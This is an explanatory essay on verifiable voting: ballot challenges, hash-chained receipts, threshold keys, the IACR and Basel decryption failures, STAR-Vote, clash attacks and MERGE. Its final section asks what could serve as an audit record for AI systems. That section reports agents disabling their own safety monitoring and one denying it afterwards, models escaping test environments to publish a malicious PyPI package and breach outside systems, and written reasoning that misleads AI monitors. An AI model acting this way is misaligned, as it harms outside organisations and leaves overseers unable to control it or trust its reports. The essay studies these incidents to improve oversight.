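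If voters challenge a fraction *c* of ballots at random and the machines falsify *k* of them, the chance that none of the false ballots is challenged is (1 − *c*)ᵏ. With *c* = 1% and *k* = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As with a risk-limiting audit, the size of the electorate doesn't matter. If each false ballot moves a vote from one candidate to the other, 300 of them change the lead by 600 votes.

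A close race is harder to protect. Fifty false ballots are enough to overturn a lead of 98 votes, and at the same challenge rate, all fifty escape detection about 60% of the time. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw a larger sample when the margin is small. With ballot challenges, the sample depends on which ballots voters challenge before anyone knows the margin, though officials can add their own challenges throughout the day.

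The formula also assumes that every voter who challenges a ballot repeats the encryption on another device, since a challenge detects nothing without that check. If only one challenger in ten does this, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that all 300 false ballots go undetected rises to 74%. Challenges must be unpredictable, because if only slow, careful voters made them, malicious software could avoid altering those voters' ballots. This was also the main objection to Wallach's live tests of ballot-marking devices.

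In Swiss internet voting, voters instead receive a sheet of codes by post, and after they vote, the system sends back the codes for their choices. If a code doesn't match the sheet, something has changed the vote. Comparing codes is easier than a challenge and tests the vote that will count, but whoever prints the sheets has to keep the codes secret.

### How many voters check?

As far as anyone has measured, very few voters verify their votes. Ali and Murray report that only a very small percentage did so in experimental trials, and warn that this could critically undermine the systems' guarantees. The extra steps also confuse people. Few of the unprompted voters in Ann Arbor reported a changed vote, though they only had to read a printout. Challenging a ballot takes longer because it means voting twice and using a second device, so probably not many more people would do it.

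Better software does not remove this problem, because the first two checks still depend on individual voters. ElectionGuard, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, can add encrypted tallying to existing voting equipment, and officials have tried it in public elections in several American states, including Wisconsin and Idaho. According to Benaloh and colleagues, it combines the trustees' proofs so that checking a decryption is as easy as if there were only one key. That helps whoever checks the total, but not the voters who must do the first two checks.

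Bundeskanzlei (2026), the Swiss Federal Chancellery's risk assessment for internet voting, considers a case in which verifiability works as designed but has no effect because nobody notices a manipulation or reports it. The assessment lists this among five risks that need particular attention.

Checking receipts should need fewer volunteers than challenging ballots. Anyone can check Alice's receipt for her, so a party or a newspaper could collect thousands of receipts and look them up. If someone checks 1% of receipts at random and 300 votes have gone missing, the chance of noticing the loss is again about 95%. But many voters will throw their receipts away, and a corrupt official who found them in the bin would know which votes they could delete without being caught.

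### Detecting an error does not repair it

Suppose Alice looks for her receipt on the board and cannot find it. The machine may never have sent the vote, the server may have dropped it, she may have mistyped the code, or she may have forged the receipt to discredit the election. She needs what Ali and Murray call *accountability*, the ability to prove to the authorities that the check failed without revealing her vote.

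A digital signature helps considerably with this. If the machine signs every receipt, a signed receipt that is missing from the board is evidence that anyone can examine. Alice could not have made it herself, so either the system lost the vote or someone misused the signing key. The signature doesn't show which, and it doesn't help a voter whose machine printed an invalid signature or nothing.

Disputes over a challenged ballot are harder to resolve. Suppose Alice says she touched "Smith", but the opened ballot contains "Jones". The mathematics proves that the machine encrypted "Jones", but it cannot show what she touched. A malicious machine, a slip of the finger and a lie all leave the same evidence, so officials face the same dilemma as with complaints about ballot-marking devices.

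A challenged ballot will not count, so it need not be secret. An official can therefore ask Alice to repeat the test in front of witnesses, announcing her choice before she touches the screen. If the machine gets it wrong again, the witnesses will see it. This is only a partial solution, because a machine that falsifies one ballot in fifty will probably pass the second test.

Cryptographic verification can prove a fault without giving officials a way to correct the result. If one opened ballot is false, others that voters cast without a challenge may be false too. Decrypting those ballots would only reveal the wrong names, because the system holds no record of the correct votes. Without a paper record to recount, the only remedy is to vote again. A purely cryptographic system can therefore be software independent, but it is usually not strongly software independent.

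### Two elections that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, elects its officers with Helios, a verifiable internet voting system. In its 2025 election, three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. One trustee lost his part. In an announcement reproduced in Gutmann (2025), *When your security is too secure*, the association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said it was technically impossible to obtain or verify the result. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association decided to hold the vote again, this time with any two of three trustees able to decrypt.

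The second failure happened in March 2026, when the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt let about 10,300 citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities vote online on four national proposals. On 5 March, three days before voting day, the canton told the Federal Chancellery that it might not be able to decrypt the votes. Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* (2026) reports that the canton at first spoke of a technical error and advised people to vote in person if they could. This advice was of little use to voters abroad. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) quotes a government spokesman as saying that officials had tried three USB sticks, all with the correct code, "but none of them worked".

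The official results in Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026) list 2,048 electronic votes as unreadable and not counted. The encrypted votes were intact, but nobody ever read them. On one proposal, to cut the broadcasting fee, the canton counted about 920 ballots from citizens abroad, fewer than half as many as it lost. The lost votes didn't change the outcome, since the canton's voters rejected the proposal by 44,314 to 18,009 and the national results were clear too. In a close vote, the country might have had to vote again.

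The canton ordered an external investigation, and the public prosecutor opened a criminal one after police experts found signs that raised an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, according to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* (2026). No explanation from either investigation has appeared in the press coverage so far. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026), from 30 November, still attributes the failure to a technical breakdown and mentions no findings. It also reports that Basel's trials remain suspended. The cantonal government accepted one voter's complaint that the failure had violated her political rights. She appealed to the Federal Supreme Court for a ruling on whether officials had also neglected their duty of care, but the court declared the appeal inadmissible.

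Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by an independent researcher who leads the rankings of Swiss Post's bug bounty programme, gives the most detailed account of what may have happened. Voters could cast their votes, so the keys for that stage must have worked. The electoral board's secret key was probably missing. The system derives this key from the board members' passwords and needs it only for the count. Each password has at least 24 characters, and the system erases it after use, so nobody could guess it or recover it from the computer. The sticks probably held those passwords.

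Reversemode doubts that three secure sticks would fail together by chance, and suspects that someone entered the wrong PIN until the sticks erased themselves. This is a guess, and a defect common to all three sticks, or a flaw in how officials stored or read them, would also explain the failure. In either case, the failures had a shared cause, even though the sticks looked like separate devices.

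### Keys that survive a loss

Defenders of verifiable voting can fairly reply that the mathematics did not fail in either case. No one announced a false result, and the IACR's mistake has a well-known remedy.

A *threshold* scheme lets any *k* of *n* trustees decrypt. When two of three are needed, each trustee's share is a point on a straight line, and the secret key is the line's value at zero. In the toy election the key is 3, so if the line rises by 2 at each step, the shares are 5, 7 and 9. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key. The first two trustees can calculate it as 2 × 5 − 7 = 3, and the last two as 3 × 7 − 2 × 9 = 3, but a single share is consistent with every possible key. In a real system the trustees create the line together and apply their shares to the encrypted total, so nobody sees the key.

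If losses are independent and each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a share, a scheme that needs all three shares fails about 3% of the time, while a two-of-three scheme fails about 0.03% of the time.

Benaloh and colleagues list the Swiss system and Helios among those that use the simpler scheme, in which the loss of any key stops the count. A programmer can write its key generation in a dozen lines of code, which a trustee with some expertise can read during the ceremony. A threshold scheme needs far more code and several rounds of secret messages between trustees. Backups can also guard against a lost key. If three trustees around a table each give a copy of their key to the person on their left, any two of them hold all three keys. But someone could steal a copy, and two trustees who conspire can read everyone's vote, which the IACR's original rule was meant to prevent.

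The protection is also weaker than it looks because the trustees are rarely independent. Benaloh and colleagues observe that in practice they tend to use identical software and press the buttons they are told to. Malicious code in that software could then leak every share, and a bug could destroy them all.

For the same reason, a two-of-three scheme would not have saved the votes in Basel if all three shares were on the sticks that failed. The canton would have needed a different kind of backup in a different place, perhaps passwords on paper in separate safes. The other cantons reviewed their procedures and added safeguards after the failure, and in April the Federal Chancellery approved their next online vote, judging a repeat very unlikely. In its risk assessment from that spring, the Chancellery listed the destruction of the means to decrypt votes as a possible cause of lost votes, but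 rated such a loss as improbable and found that the overall situation had not changed much since January. That seems too relaxed only weeks after a canton lost 2,048 votes. Michael Hermann, a Swiss political scientist, rejected the canton's distinction between its own mistake and the voting system, telling Swissinfo that a system should be secure enough to rule out human error. No system can meet that standard, but deciding how many keys can be lost before the votes become unreadable is part of designing one.

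## What did STAR-Vote gain by combining the two?

STAR-Vote mainly gained a way to recover from faults. When a purely cryptographic system exposes a false or unreadable vote, the only remedy may be to vote again, but STAR-Vote would have kept a readable paper record of every encrypted vote. Auditors could also have compared the two records without waiting for voters to challenge anything. However, one machine would have produced both records and could have put the same false vote in each. No county ever used the system, so the evidence comes from analysis of the design.

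### A design for one county

*STAR-Vote* (Bell, Benaloh and colleagues, 2013) sets out the design that Travis County's election officials developed with academic experts in cryptography, statistics and usability. Benaloh, Byrne and colleagues (2012) called it a "belt and suspenders" approach in an early draft with the same title.

County officials did not want hand-marked ballots because they had struggled with ambiguous marks. Residents could vote early at any of more than 20 places, so every place had to offer every version of the ballot. American ballots can also list 100 contests or more. The equipment had to run all day without mains power, which ruled out laser printers, since one might print only 60 ballots on a 26-kilogram backup battery. The designers chose a touchscreen and a thermal printer, which would print only a list of the voter's choices.

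### One ballot, from the screen to the audit

Suppose Alice votes on a STAR-Vote terminal.

1. A poll worker confirms her registration. The *controller*, a computer at the poll workers' desk, prints a five-digit code that brings up the right version of the ballot. No record links the code to her name.
2. Alice enters the code at any free terminal, makes her choices and reviews them on the screen.
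3. The terminal encrypts her vote and prints a sheet that she can tear in two. One part is her ballot, with her choices in plain text and a serial number. The other is her receipt, with the terminal's number, the time and a hash of 16 to 20 characters that does not reveal her choices.
4. If she is satisfied, she puts the ballot in the box. A scanner on the box reads the serial number and reports it to the controller. The encrypted vote counts only once this has happened.
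5. If she is not satisfied, or wants to test the terminal, she takes the ballot to a poll worker. The poll worker marks it as spoiled, hands it back and lets her vote again.
6. After the polls close, officials publish the encrypted votes with proofs that each is valid. Alice can look up her receipt.
7. Officials combine the cast votes into an encrypted total, and the trustees decrypt it and prove that they did so correctly. They also decrypt each spoiled ballot separately.
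8. Auditors draw a random sample of paper ballots and compare each one with its electronic record.

Steps 4 and 5 are a cast-or-challenge test, though nobody asks Alice whether she wants to cast or challenge. Once she holds the sheet, the terminal has printed the hash and can no longer change what it encrypted, and it has no information about where she will take the sheet. Her vote counts and stays secret if she takes it to the box, but the trustees will decrypt it if she goes to the poll worker instead. Voters who don't know about the test can ignore it, and Bell and colleagues expected this to make the system much easier to use than earlier versions.

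The test is also easier because Alice does not have to repeat the encryption on a second device. The trustees open the spoiled ballots, and anyone can check their proofs. She only has to compare the names on the website with those on her spoiled printout. If the printout shows Smith and the opened vote contains Jones, she has physical evidence that the terminal printed one vote and encrypted another. In a system without paper, that dispute can't be settled, because there is no record of what she chose.

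However, this evidence depends on the paper being genuine. A dishonest voter with a similar printer could forge a sheet to discredit the election, so Bell and colleagues suggest digital signatures, watermarked paper or a poll worker's signature. The test is also slow, because the trustees open spoiled ballots only after the election. A terminal that alters votes could therefore stay in use all day.

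### What the receipt commits to

Bell and colleagues give the hash on a terminal's *i*th receipt as:

*z*ᵢ = H(E_K(*v*), *m*, *z*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *v* is the voter's choices, K is the election's public key, and E_K(*v*) is the encrypted vote. H is the hash function, *m* is the terminal's number, and *z*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash on the terminal's previous receipt. The encrypted vote links the receipt to one set of choices without revealing them. The terminal's number prevents anyone from presenting the record as another terminal's. The previous hash links the receipt to every earlier vote on that terminal. The chain starts from *z*₀, an unpredictable value that officials choose for each election, so nobody can prepare a false chain in advance.

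If a corrupt official deletes the 57th vote, none of the later receipts will match the published chain, so any voter who kept one can expose the deletion. Without a chain, an official who found the 57th voter's receipt in a bin could safely delete that vote. The election office also signs the last hash when the polls close, which protects the end of the chain.

The full protocol has two chains. Voters' receipts come from the public chain, while the internal chain also records events such as the addition or removal of a machine. Every terminal in the polling place stores a copy of the vote records.

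### Matching paper to electronic votes

The most efficient audits need an electronic record of each ballot. Merced County had to get these records from a graduate student's software, but STAR-Vote would produce them itself. But publishing complete ballots would endanger secrecy. A vote buyer could tell Alice to choose Smith for sheriff and fill in 20 minor contests in a particular pattern. With two candidates in each contest, there are 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million, so a published ballot with that pattern would almost certainly be hers.

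STAR-Vote avoids this by splitting each ballot into separate contests:

1. The terminal gives each ballot a long random number, *bid*, and puts it in a barcode on the paper ballot but not on the receipt.
2. For each contest *r*, the terminal computes H(*bid*‖*r*), the hash of the ballot number joined to the name of the contest. It encrypts this hash and attaches it to the encrypted vote.
3. After the polls close, the trustees shuffle the votes in each contest separately and decrypt them with their hashes. The result is one list for each contest, with a hash beside every vote.
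4. An auditor who draws a paper ballot reads its number, computes H(*bid*‖sheriff), finds that hash in the sheriff list and compares the vote beside it with the paper. The auditor repeats this for the other contests.

Without the ballot number, no one can tell which line in the sheriff list belongs with which line in the school board list. The number has to be long because if it had only six digits, anyone could try every possibility and link the lists. Auditors see all the choices on the ballots they draw, but they would see those on the paper anyway.

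The ballots also don't have to stay in order. The designers had seen people drop stacks of ballots and then be unable to restore the original sequence.

### Three lines of evidence

Bell and colleagues call the combination "triple assurance". The encrypted tally proves that the announced total follows from the published votes. Challenges and receipts let voters check that those votes match their choices. The risk-limiting audit checks the electronic votes against the paper ballots, which also remain available for a full hand count.

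The STAR-Vote paper gives several reasons for combining paper audits with end-to-end cryptography. A receipt can show a voter that the total includes her own vote, which an audit of a sample cannot do. Cryptography can show that something went wrong without showing where, and it can fail completely, so the paper ballots serve as a backup. The audit can also expose terminals whose paper and encrypted votes disagree, even if no voter challenges them.

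The last reason seems the most important, given how few voters verify anything. A risk-limiting audit keeps its guarantee no matter how few voters make challenges, as long as the paper record is sound.

The audit also addresses a serious weakness of the challenges, which Agrawal, Tomer and colleagues (2019) describe in *An individually verifiable voting protocol*. A corrupted STAR-Vote terminal could limit its cheating to voters who seem unlikely to challenge it. They add that this is a particular risk in societies where people lack the confidence to question officials. Auditors draw ballots at random, so these voters' ballots are as likely to be checked as anyone else's.

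The three lines are less independent than they look. Bell and colleagues expect the audit to find very few discrepancies "because the voting terminal generates both the electronic vote data and the paper ballot". If the two records agree, the terminal recorded the same vote in both, but that vote may still be wrong.

### Five faults

The table applies the design's checks to five possible faults.

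| Fault | What would catch it | Could officials repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The terminal prints Smith but encrypts Jones | The risk-limiting audit, or a voter who spoils a ballot and compares the names | Yes, with a full hand count |
| Someone deletes an encrypted vote | The hash chain, a missing receipt, or a compliance audit that finds more paper ballots than electronic votes | Yes, because the paper ballot is still in the box |
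| A ballot box disappears | The compliance audit, because the scanner recorded ballots that nobody can find | Partly: the trustees can still count the encrypted votes, but auditors cannot compare them with paper |
| Trustees lose parts of the key | The attempt to decrypt the total | Yes, with the remaining parts if there are enough, or with a full hand count |
| The voter chooses Smith, and the terminal prints and encrypts Jones | Only a voter who reads the printout carefully | Only for voters who notice in time and vote again |

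The first four rows show what the combination gained. If a ballot box were lost, officials could recover its votes from the encrypted records, which they could not do with paper alone. The encrypted votes are useless without the key, but STAR-Vote has a threshold scheme for its trustees, so it could survive losing one part of the key, unlike the cryptographers' association in 2025. If too many parts were lost, officials would still have the paper, but they would have to count every contest by hand because they would lack the decrypted lists needed for an efficient audit.

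A lost ballot box is harder to deal with. Officials still know which encrypted votes to include, because the scanner on the box has already reported which ballots went in. But the only evidence that those votes are correct comes from the voters who made challenges, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough.

None of the three lines of evidence covers the common failure in the last row. Suppose a terminal changes 1,000 votes from Smith to Jones. If 6.6% of voters report the error, as in the unprompted group in Ann Arbor, 934 false votes remain. A spoiled ballot would show Jones both on paper and after decryption. The audit would find that the records match, and a full hand count would confirm the wrong total. Election monitors could find the fault by voting for known candidates and spoiling the ballots, but they could not recover other people's votes.

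Bell and colleagues knew that voters are poor at spotting such changes. They planned to print a party symbol beside each choice so that voters could scan the list quickly, but had not yet chosen the symbols. They rejected a proposal to have every voter review the paper at a second station because it would have made voting too cumbersome.

This weakness comes from the county's decision to avoid hand-marked ballots. Other ways of combining paper and cryptography do not have it. In Scantegrity II, an earlier system that Takoma Park, Maryland, used in a city election, voters mark a paper ballot by hand and get a confirmation code.

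### What the model checkers verified

Moran and Wallach (2017), in *Verification of STAR-Vote and Evaluation of FDR and ProVerif*, analysed a simplified version of the system with two programs that search for attacks on a protocol, and tested only whether votes stay secret.

They compared two elections. In one, Alice votes for Smith and Bob for Jones, and in the other they swap. The votes are secret if an attacker who can read, intercept and forge messages cannot tell the two apart. ProVerif confirmed this in about 1.5 seconds. FDR confirmed it for two or three voters, except when all but one of them worked for the attacker. In that case the attacker can find the remaining vote by subtracting the others from the total, as in any election that publishes a total.

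The model left out the encrypted tally, the challenges and the risk-limiting audit, so the result doesn't show whether STAR-Vote would count votes correctly. FDR could not handle the hash chain either, and crashed after 17 hours on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. ProVerif took a couple of minutes to check an extended model that included the chain. However, it sometimes approved models that contained mistakes, so the reliability of its approval depends on how carefully the researchers described the system.

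### Two voters with the same receipt

A more worrying problem came from two of STAR-Vote's own designers. In a *clash attack*, corrupt software gives two voters the same receipt. Pereira and Wallach (2017), in *Clash Attacks and the STAR-Vote System*, show how this could work if an attacker controlled every computer in a polling place:

1. Alice votes for Smith. The terminal encrypts her vote correctly and prints her receipt.
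2. Bob makes exactly the same choices. The terminal prints a correct paper ballot for him, but puts Alice's hash on his receipt.
3. The terminal adds an encrypted vote for Jones in place of Bob's.

Alice and Bob each find their hash on the website, without realising they are looking at the same entry. The number of votes is right, and every cryptographic proof is valid.

The audit may also miss the fraud. If Bob's paper ballot has its own number, an auditor who draws it will find no matching vote for Smith. But the terminal can print Alice's ballot number on Bob's paper. Whichever of the two ballots the auditor draws, its number leads to Alice's electronic vote, which matches. The false vote for Jones has no paper ballot, but the auditor starts from the paper and so never looks for one. The auditor cannot easily start from the electronic votes instead, because the hashes that protect secrecy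 also hide which paper ballot belongs to each vote.

A challenge could expose the attack. If Bob spoils his ballot, the system has to mark the shared entry as spoiled even though Alice cast hers. Someone might notice that the entry is marked as both cast and spoiled, or Alice might complain. Pereira and Wallach conclude that the published records can reveal every version of the attack, but that the original design had no procedure for checking them.

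Their cheapest remedy is to have observers scan voters' receipts with a phone app as the voters leave. Anyone can do this because receipts reveal nothing about the votes, and the same hash on two different receipts is evidence of a clash. An attacker who has taken over the county's equipment would still not control the phones.

They also propose a *bijection audit*, which checks that each paper ballot has its own number. Sorting 1,000 ballots by hand would take 16 poll workers almost five and a half hours, so the audit uses a sample. Workers roll dice to choose the first digits of a ballot number, pull out every ballot whose number starts with those digits and look for duplicates. If a ballot is in the sample, any other ballot with the same number is too. If 30 of the numbers in a box of 1,000 ballots are duplicated, a sample of about 95 ballots has a 95% chance of containing a matching pair.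 An ordinary random sample of the same size has only about a 24% chance.

An attacker could respond by giving all the false ballots the same number, so that the dice would select either all of them or none. In that case, ordinary random samples work better. If 1% of the ballots at a polling place share one number, a sample of 100 has a 26% chance of including at least two of them. With samples from ten such polling places, the chance that at least one sample does so is 95%.

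It is less clear how officials should respond once they find a duplicate. A hand count would work if the clash were the only attack, because the paper ballots would be correct, but Pereira and Wallach warn that an attacker who had already tampered with the paper might stage a small clash to make officials rely on it. They recommend judging each polling place separately, using the seals, the hash chains and the condition of the machines to decide which record is more trustworthy. A second record therefore helps with recovery only if officials have a sound way to choose between the two when they disagree.

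### Why nobody built it

In late 2016, Travis County asked companies for proposals to build STAR-Vote, dividing the work into five modules so that several companies could share it. Twelve companies responded, but the county commissioners rejected all the proposals. A week later, on 3 October 2017, the county clerk, Dana DeBeauvoir, told the commissioners that no combination of the bids made a complete system, according to the Austin Monitor.

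The Travis County Clerk's *STAR Vote*, an account of the decision, lists the missing parts, which were ordinary software for defining ballots, handling postal votes and tallying results. The county would have had to write all of this itself, as well as the new encryption software, and then get the system certified. Bell and colleagues had deliberately set certification aside while designing the system. The county also wanted to replace its ageing machines before the 2020 presidential election.

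DeBeauvoir mainly blamed the requirement for open-source software, which would have deprived companies of licence fees. Wallach, who led the design team, blamed the established manufacturers, which had been free to copy the published design since 2013. "They could have been working on it for years, but they didn't," he told the Austin Chronicle. According to the paper, the county expected STAR-Vote to cost $10–12 million, compared with $14–16 million for a standard product. By the clerk's count, the county had spent about $330,000 on the project.

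These explanations are compatible, because the lower price that attracted the county also made the system unattractive to the companies. The failure is therefore little evidence of whether the design was sound, but it shows that publishing a good design is not enough to get it built when nobody has a commercial reason to build it.

### Later hybrids

STAR-Vote needs a polling place with a ballot box, which voters abroad do not have. *MERGE* (Adida, Caron and colleagues, 2024) adapts the combination for American military personnel overseas, whose postal ballots may arrive too late. The voter identifies herself with a military smart card at a supervised polling place. A machine sends her encrypted vote home immediately, and she mails a paper ballot. Officials use the electronic vote for the preliminary results and the paper ballot for the risk-limiting audit, which usually happens days or weeks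 later.

If a paper ballot has not arrived by then, the auditors treat it as a vote against the reported winner. Missing ballots can therefore cause an unnecessary hand count, but they can't make a false result more likely to pass the audit. MERGE also deals with the weakness behind clash attacks. Officials scan the serial number of every paper ballot that arrives, record whether each electronic vote has no match, one match or several, and treat a vote with no match as missing paper.

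Unlike STAR-Vote, MERGE doesn't let voters check that their own electronic votes are correct. It only limits the chance that enough of those votes are wrong to change the winner. Adida and colleagues also assume that voters check their printouts, that the envelopes are correctly addressed, and that instructions come from a trustworthy source, such as a poster, not the machine.

Two of STAR-Vote's designers took opposite sides on MERGE. Wallach managed the programme that funded it at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Stark co-wrote the most detailed criticism, *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (Appel and Stark, 2024). The paper argues that voters would not check their printouts, so a hacked machine that put the same false vote on paper and in the electronic record could keep about 93% of the votes it stole. The machine could also print a wrong address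 on the envelopes of voters who chose the candidate the hacker opposed.

Their other objections concern the law. By their count, only 5% of American voters live in states where a risk-limiting audit can change the result, and even those states audit only some contests. In most states, removing an electronic vote after counting it would be illegal, even if the audit showed that the vote should not count. They would keep the machines for printing and tracking postal ballots, but drop the electronic votes.

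Appel and Stark's technical objections seem easier to meet than their legal ones. Adida and colleagues note that MERGE would work equally well if voters marked their ballots by hand and a scanner made the encrypted copy, and officials could supply pre-addressed envelopes. But without a binding audit, the electronic votes would decide the election regardless of the paper ballots.

*MultiBallot* (2026) applies a similar combination to signature collection in Switzerland, where people can support a proposal on paper or online. When someone signs on paper, the office that receives the form adds an encrypted record of support in that person's name. The signer can check what the office entered. The officials who count the signatures check that the encrypted record shows support for every person with a paper form, and that the office added no support for anyone without one.

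## What could serve as the paper record of an AI system?

No AI record does everything that a hand-marked ballot does. A voter who uses a machine chooses a candidate before it prints anything, so she can compare the paper with her own choice. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has no answer in mind to compare with the reply, and an agent may work for a day with nobody watching. Most records come from the company or the AI system itself. The best substitutes are records kept by someone else involved at the time, such as a user, an outside service or a person who approved an action.

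| Record | Who writes it | Who could confirm it at the time | Could the AI system alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The company's software | The user, for her own conversation | Only if it can reach the stored files |
| Agent's action log | The harness that runs the agent | Services the agent contacted, or a person who approved the action | Yes, if it can write to the machine that holds the log |
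| Written reasoning | The model | Nobody | It writes all of it |
| Training notes | The company's engineers | Their colleagues | Only if it helps to keep them |
| Evaluation report | The company or an outside tester | Whoever ran the tests | Indirectly, by behaving better in tests |
| Incident report | Usually the company | Victims and outside services, if they noticed | Indirectly, through the logs and reasoning behind the report |

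Agents pose the greatest risk of alteration because they often have permission to change files and settings. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

### What transcripts can establish

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's computer. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment had left the connection open.

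The transcripts contain each action and the reasoning the model wrote before it, so reviewers could reconstruct the incidents in detail. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It spent most of the run trying to open an account, which involved looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and published the package at about action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

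Reviewers can also load a transcript up to a chosen point, run the model again from there and see how often it does the same thing, which election officials can't do with a ballot. This changed the verdict on another of the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, credited an internal research model with stopping its attack once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The transcript was accurate, but the good behaviour in it may have been luck. An outsider with the transcript but no access to the model could not have found this out.

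Finding the right transcript is a separate problem. In July the company used AI agents to search 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity.

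People can read individual transcripts without special software, but 481 million are too many to read, so they need software to choose which ones. In this case, the software was a model from the same family as the models under investigation.

Random samples, which work well for ballots, would not help much. The three incidents in the July report involved six runs out of 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of those six. An election audit can use a small sample because changing the winner usually takes many false ballots, whereas a single agent run can do serious harm.

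### Does written reasoning show why a model acted?

Many models write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. It reads like an explanation, but an outside observer cannot confirm that it gives the real reasons for the answer or action.

Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by putting a hint in the prompt. If the answer follows the hint but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), in its summary of the field, cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), who both found that this happens frequently. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often continue reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

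More encouragingly, Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx and colleagues (2025) found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model that can't do a long calculation in one step has to use the intermediate results it writes down. Written reasoning may therefore be more reliable on hard problems than where the model could have acted without it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes a more direct test. If the reasoning is faithful, information from the prompt should reach the answer only through the written text. The researchers compare the model's normal answers with those it gives when it can use only the reasoning or only the prompt. If the prompt alone produces the same answer, and changing the reasoning makes no difference, the reasoning probably justifies an answer the model had already reached.

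The Mythos 5 incident provides a more realistic case. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. The July report accepted this as its belief, but by September Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed". Three experiments contributed to the change:

- **Evidence out of context.** Reviewers showed separate copies of the model each result that its actions had produced, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly done so for only 1%.
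- **Edited evidence.** Reviewers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.
- **Private questions.** When reviewers asked whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. When they described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the figure was 27%.

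The second experiment is the most informative. If the model had gone ahead because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it stop more often, but it did not. The model's beliefs may still have mattered, because it never uploaded the package by the original route when a line stated outright that the target was a live host on the public internet. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

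The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to what would have changed its behaviour, but none of this proves that the model lied. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was misleading anyone, and relied heavily on other AI models to classify the model's statements.

The reasoning can also mislead automated reviewers. An AI monitor that read the whole Mythos 5 transcript flagged about 1% of the actions. When reviewers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the research model's transcript, the reasoning helped, because the monitor would probably have missed that attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. It is sensible to judge the actions on their own first, and then check the reasoning for anything they do not reveal.

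### Notes and reports from the company

Training notes can record the reasons for decisions, which a log of the computation cannot. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only the first practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The second version behaved slightly worse in tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

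That account is candid, but the company wrote it after the incidents. Notes written at the time would be better evidence of what the engineers knew when they made their decisions, although only the engineers' colleagues could confirm them.

Evaluation reports can describe the tests accurately and still give a wrong impression of how a model will behave in use. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, partly because none of them combined mixed signs of reality with a task that had no permitted solution. The company also warns that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. Reports from outside testers are valuable because they don't depend on the developer to notice a problem. In August 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, according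 to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Incident reports repeat any mistakes in the records behind them. On 10 September the company corrected its assessment to say that PyPI had removed the malicious package in less than an hour rather than after about 90 minutes, and that the research model had got into one neighbouring system rather than several. Press coverage adds little independent confirmation. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists stories about the July incidents from BleepingComputer and Reuters, but both rely on the company's announcement.

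### Who else keeps a record?

Outside services can log what an agent does to them. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the platform's own log of more than 17,000 events. The company published this account before it knew whose agent was responsible.

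Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had escaped from a test environment and carried out the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face traced the attack to a malicious dataset, while OpenAI said the models got in through stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Outsiders could see this discrepancy only because Hugging Face had its own log. However, that log could not identify the model, and a service's log normally covers only the part of an agent's work that reaches the service.

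These logs are also useless if nobody looks at them. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusions. PyPI's own security systems, however, removed the malicious package automatically. Both Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environment, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

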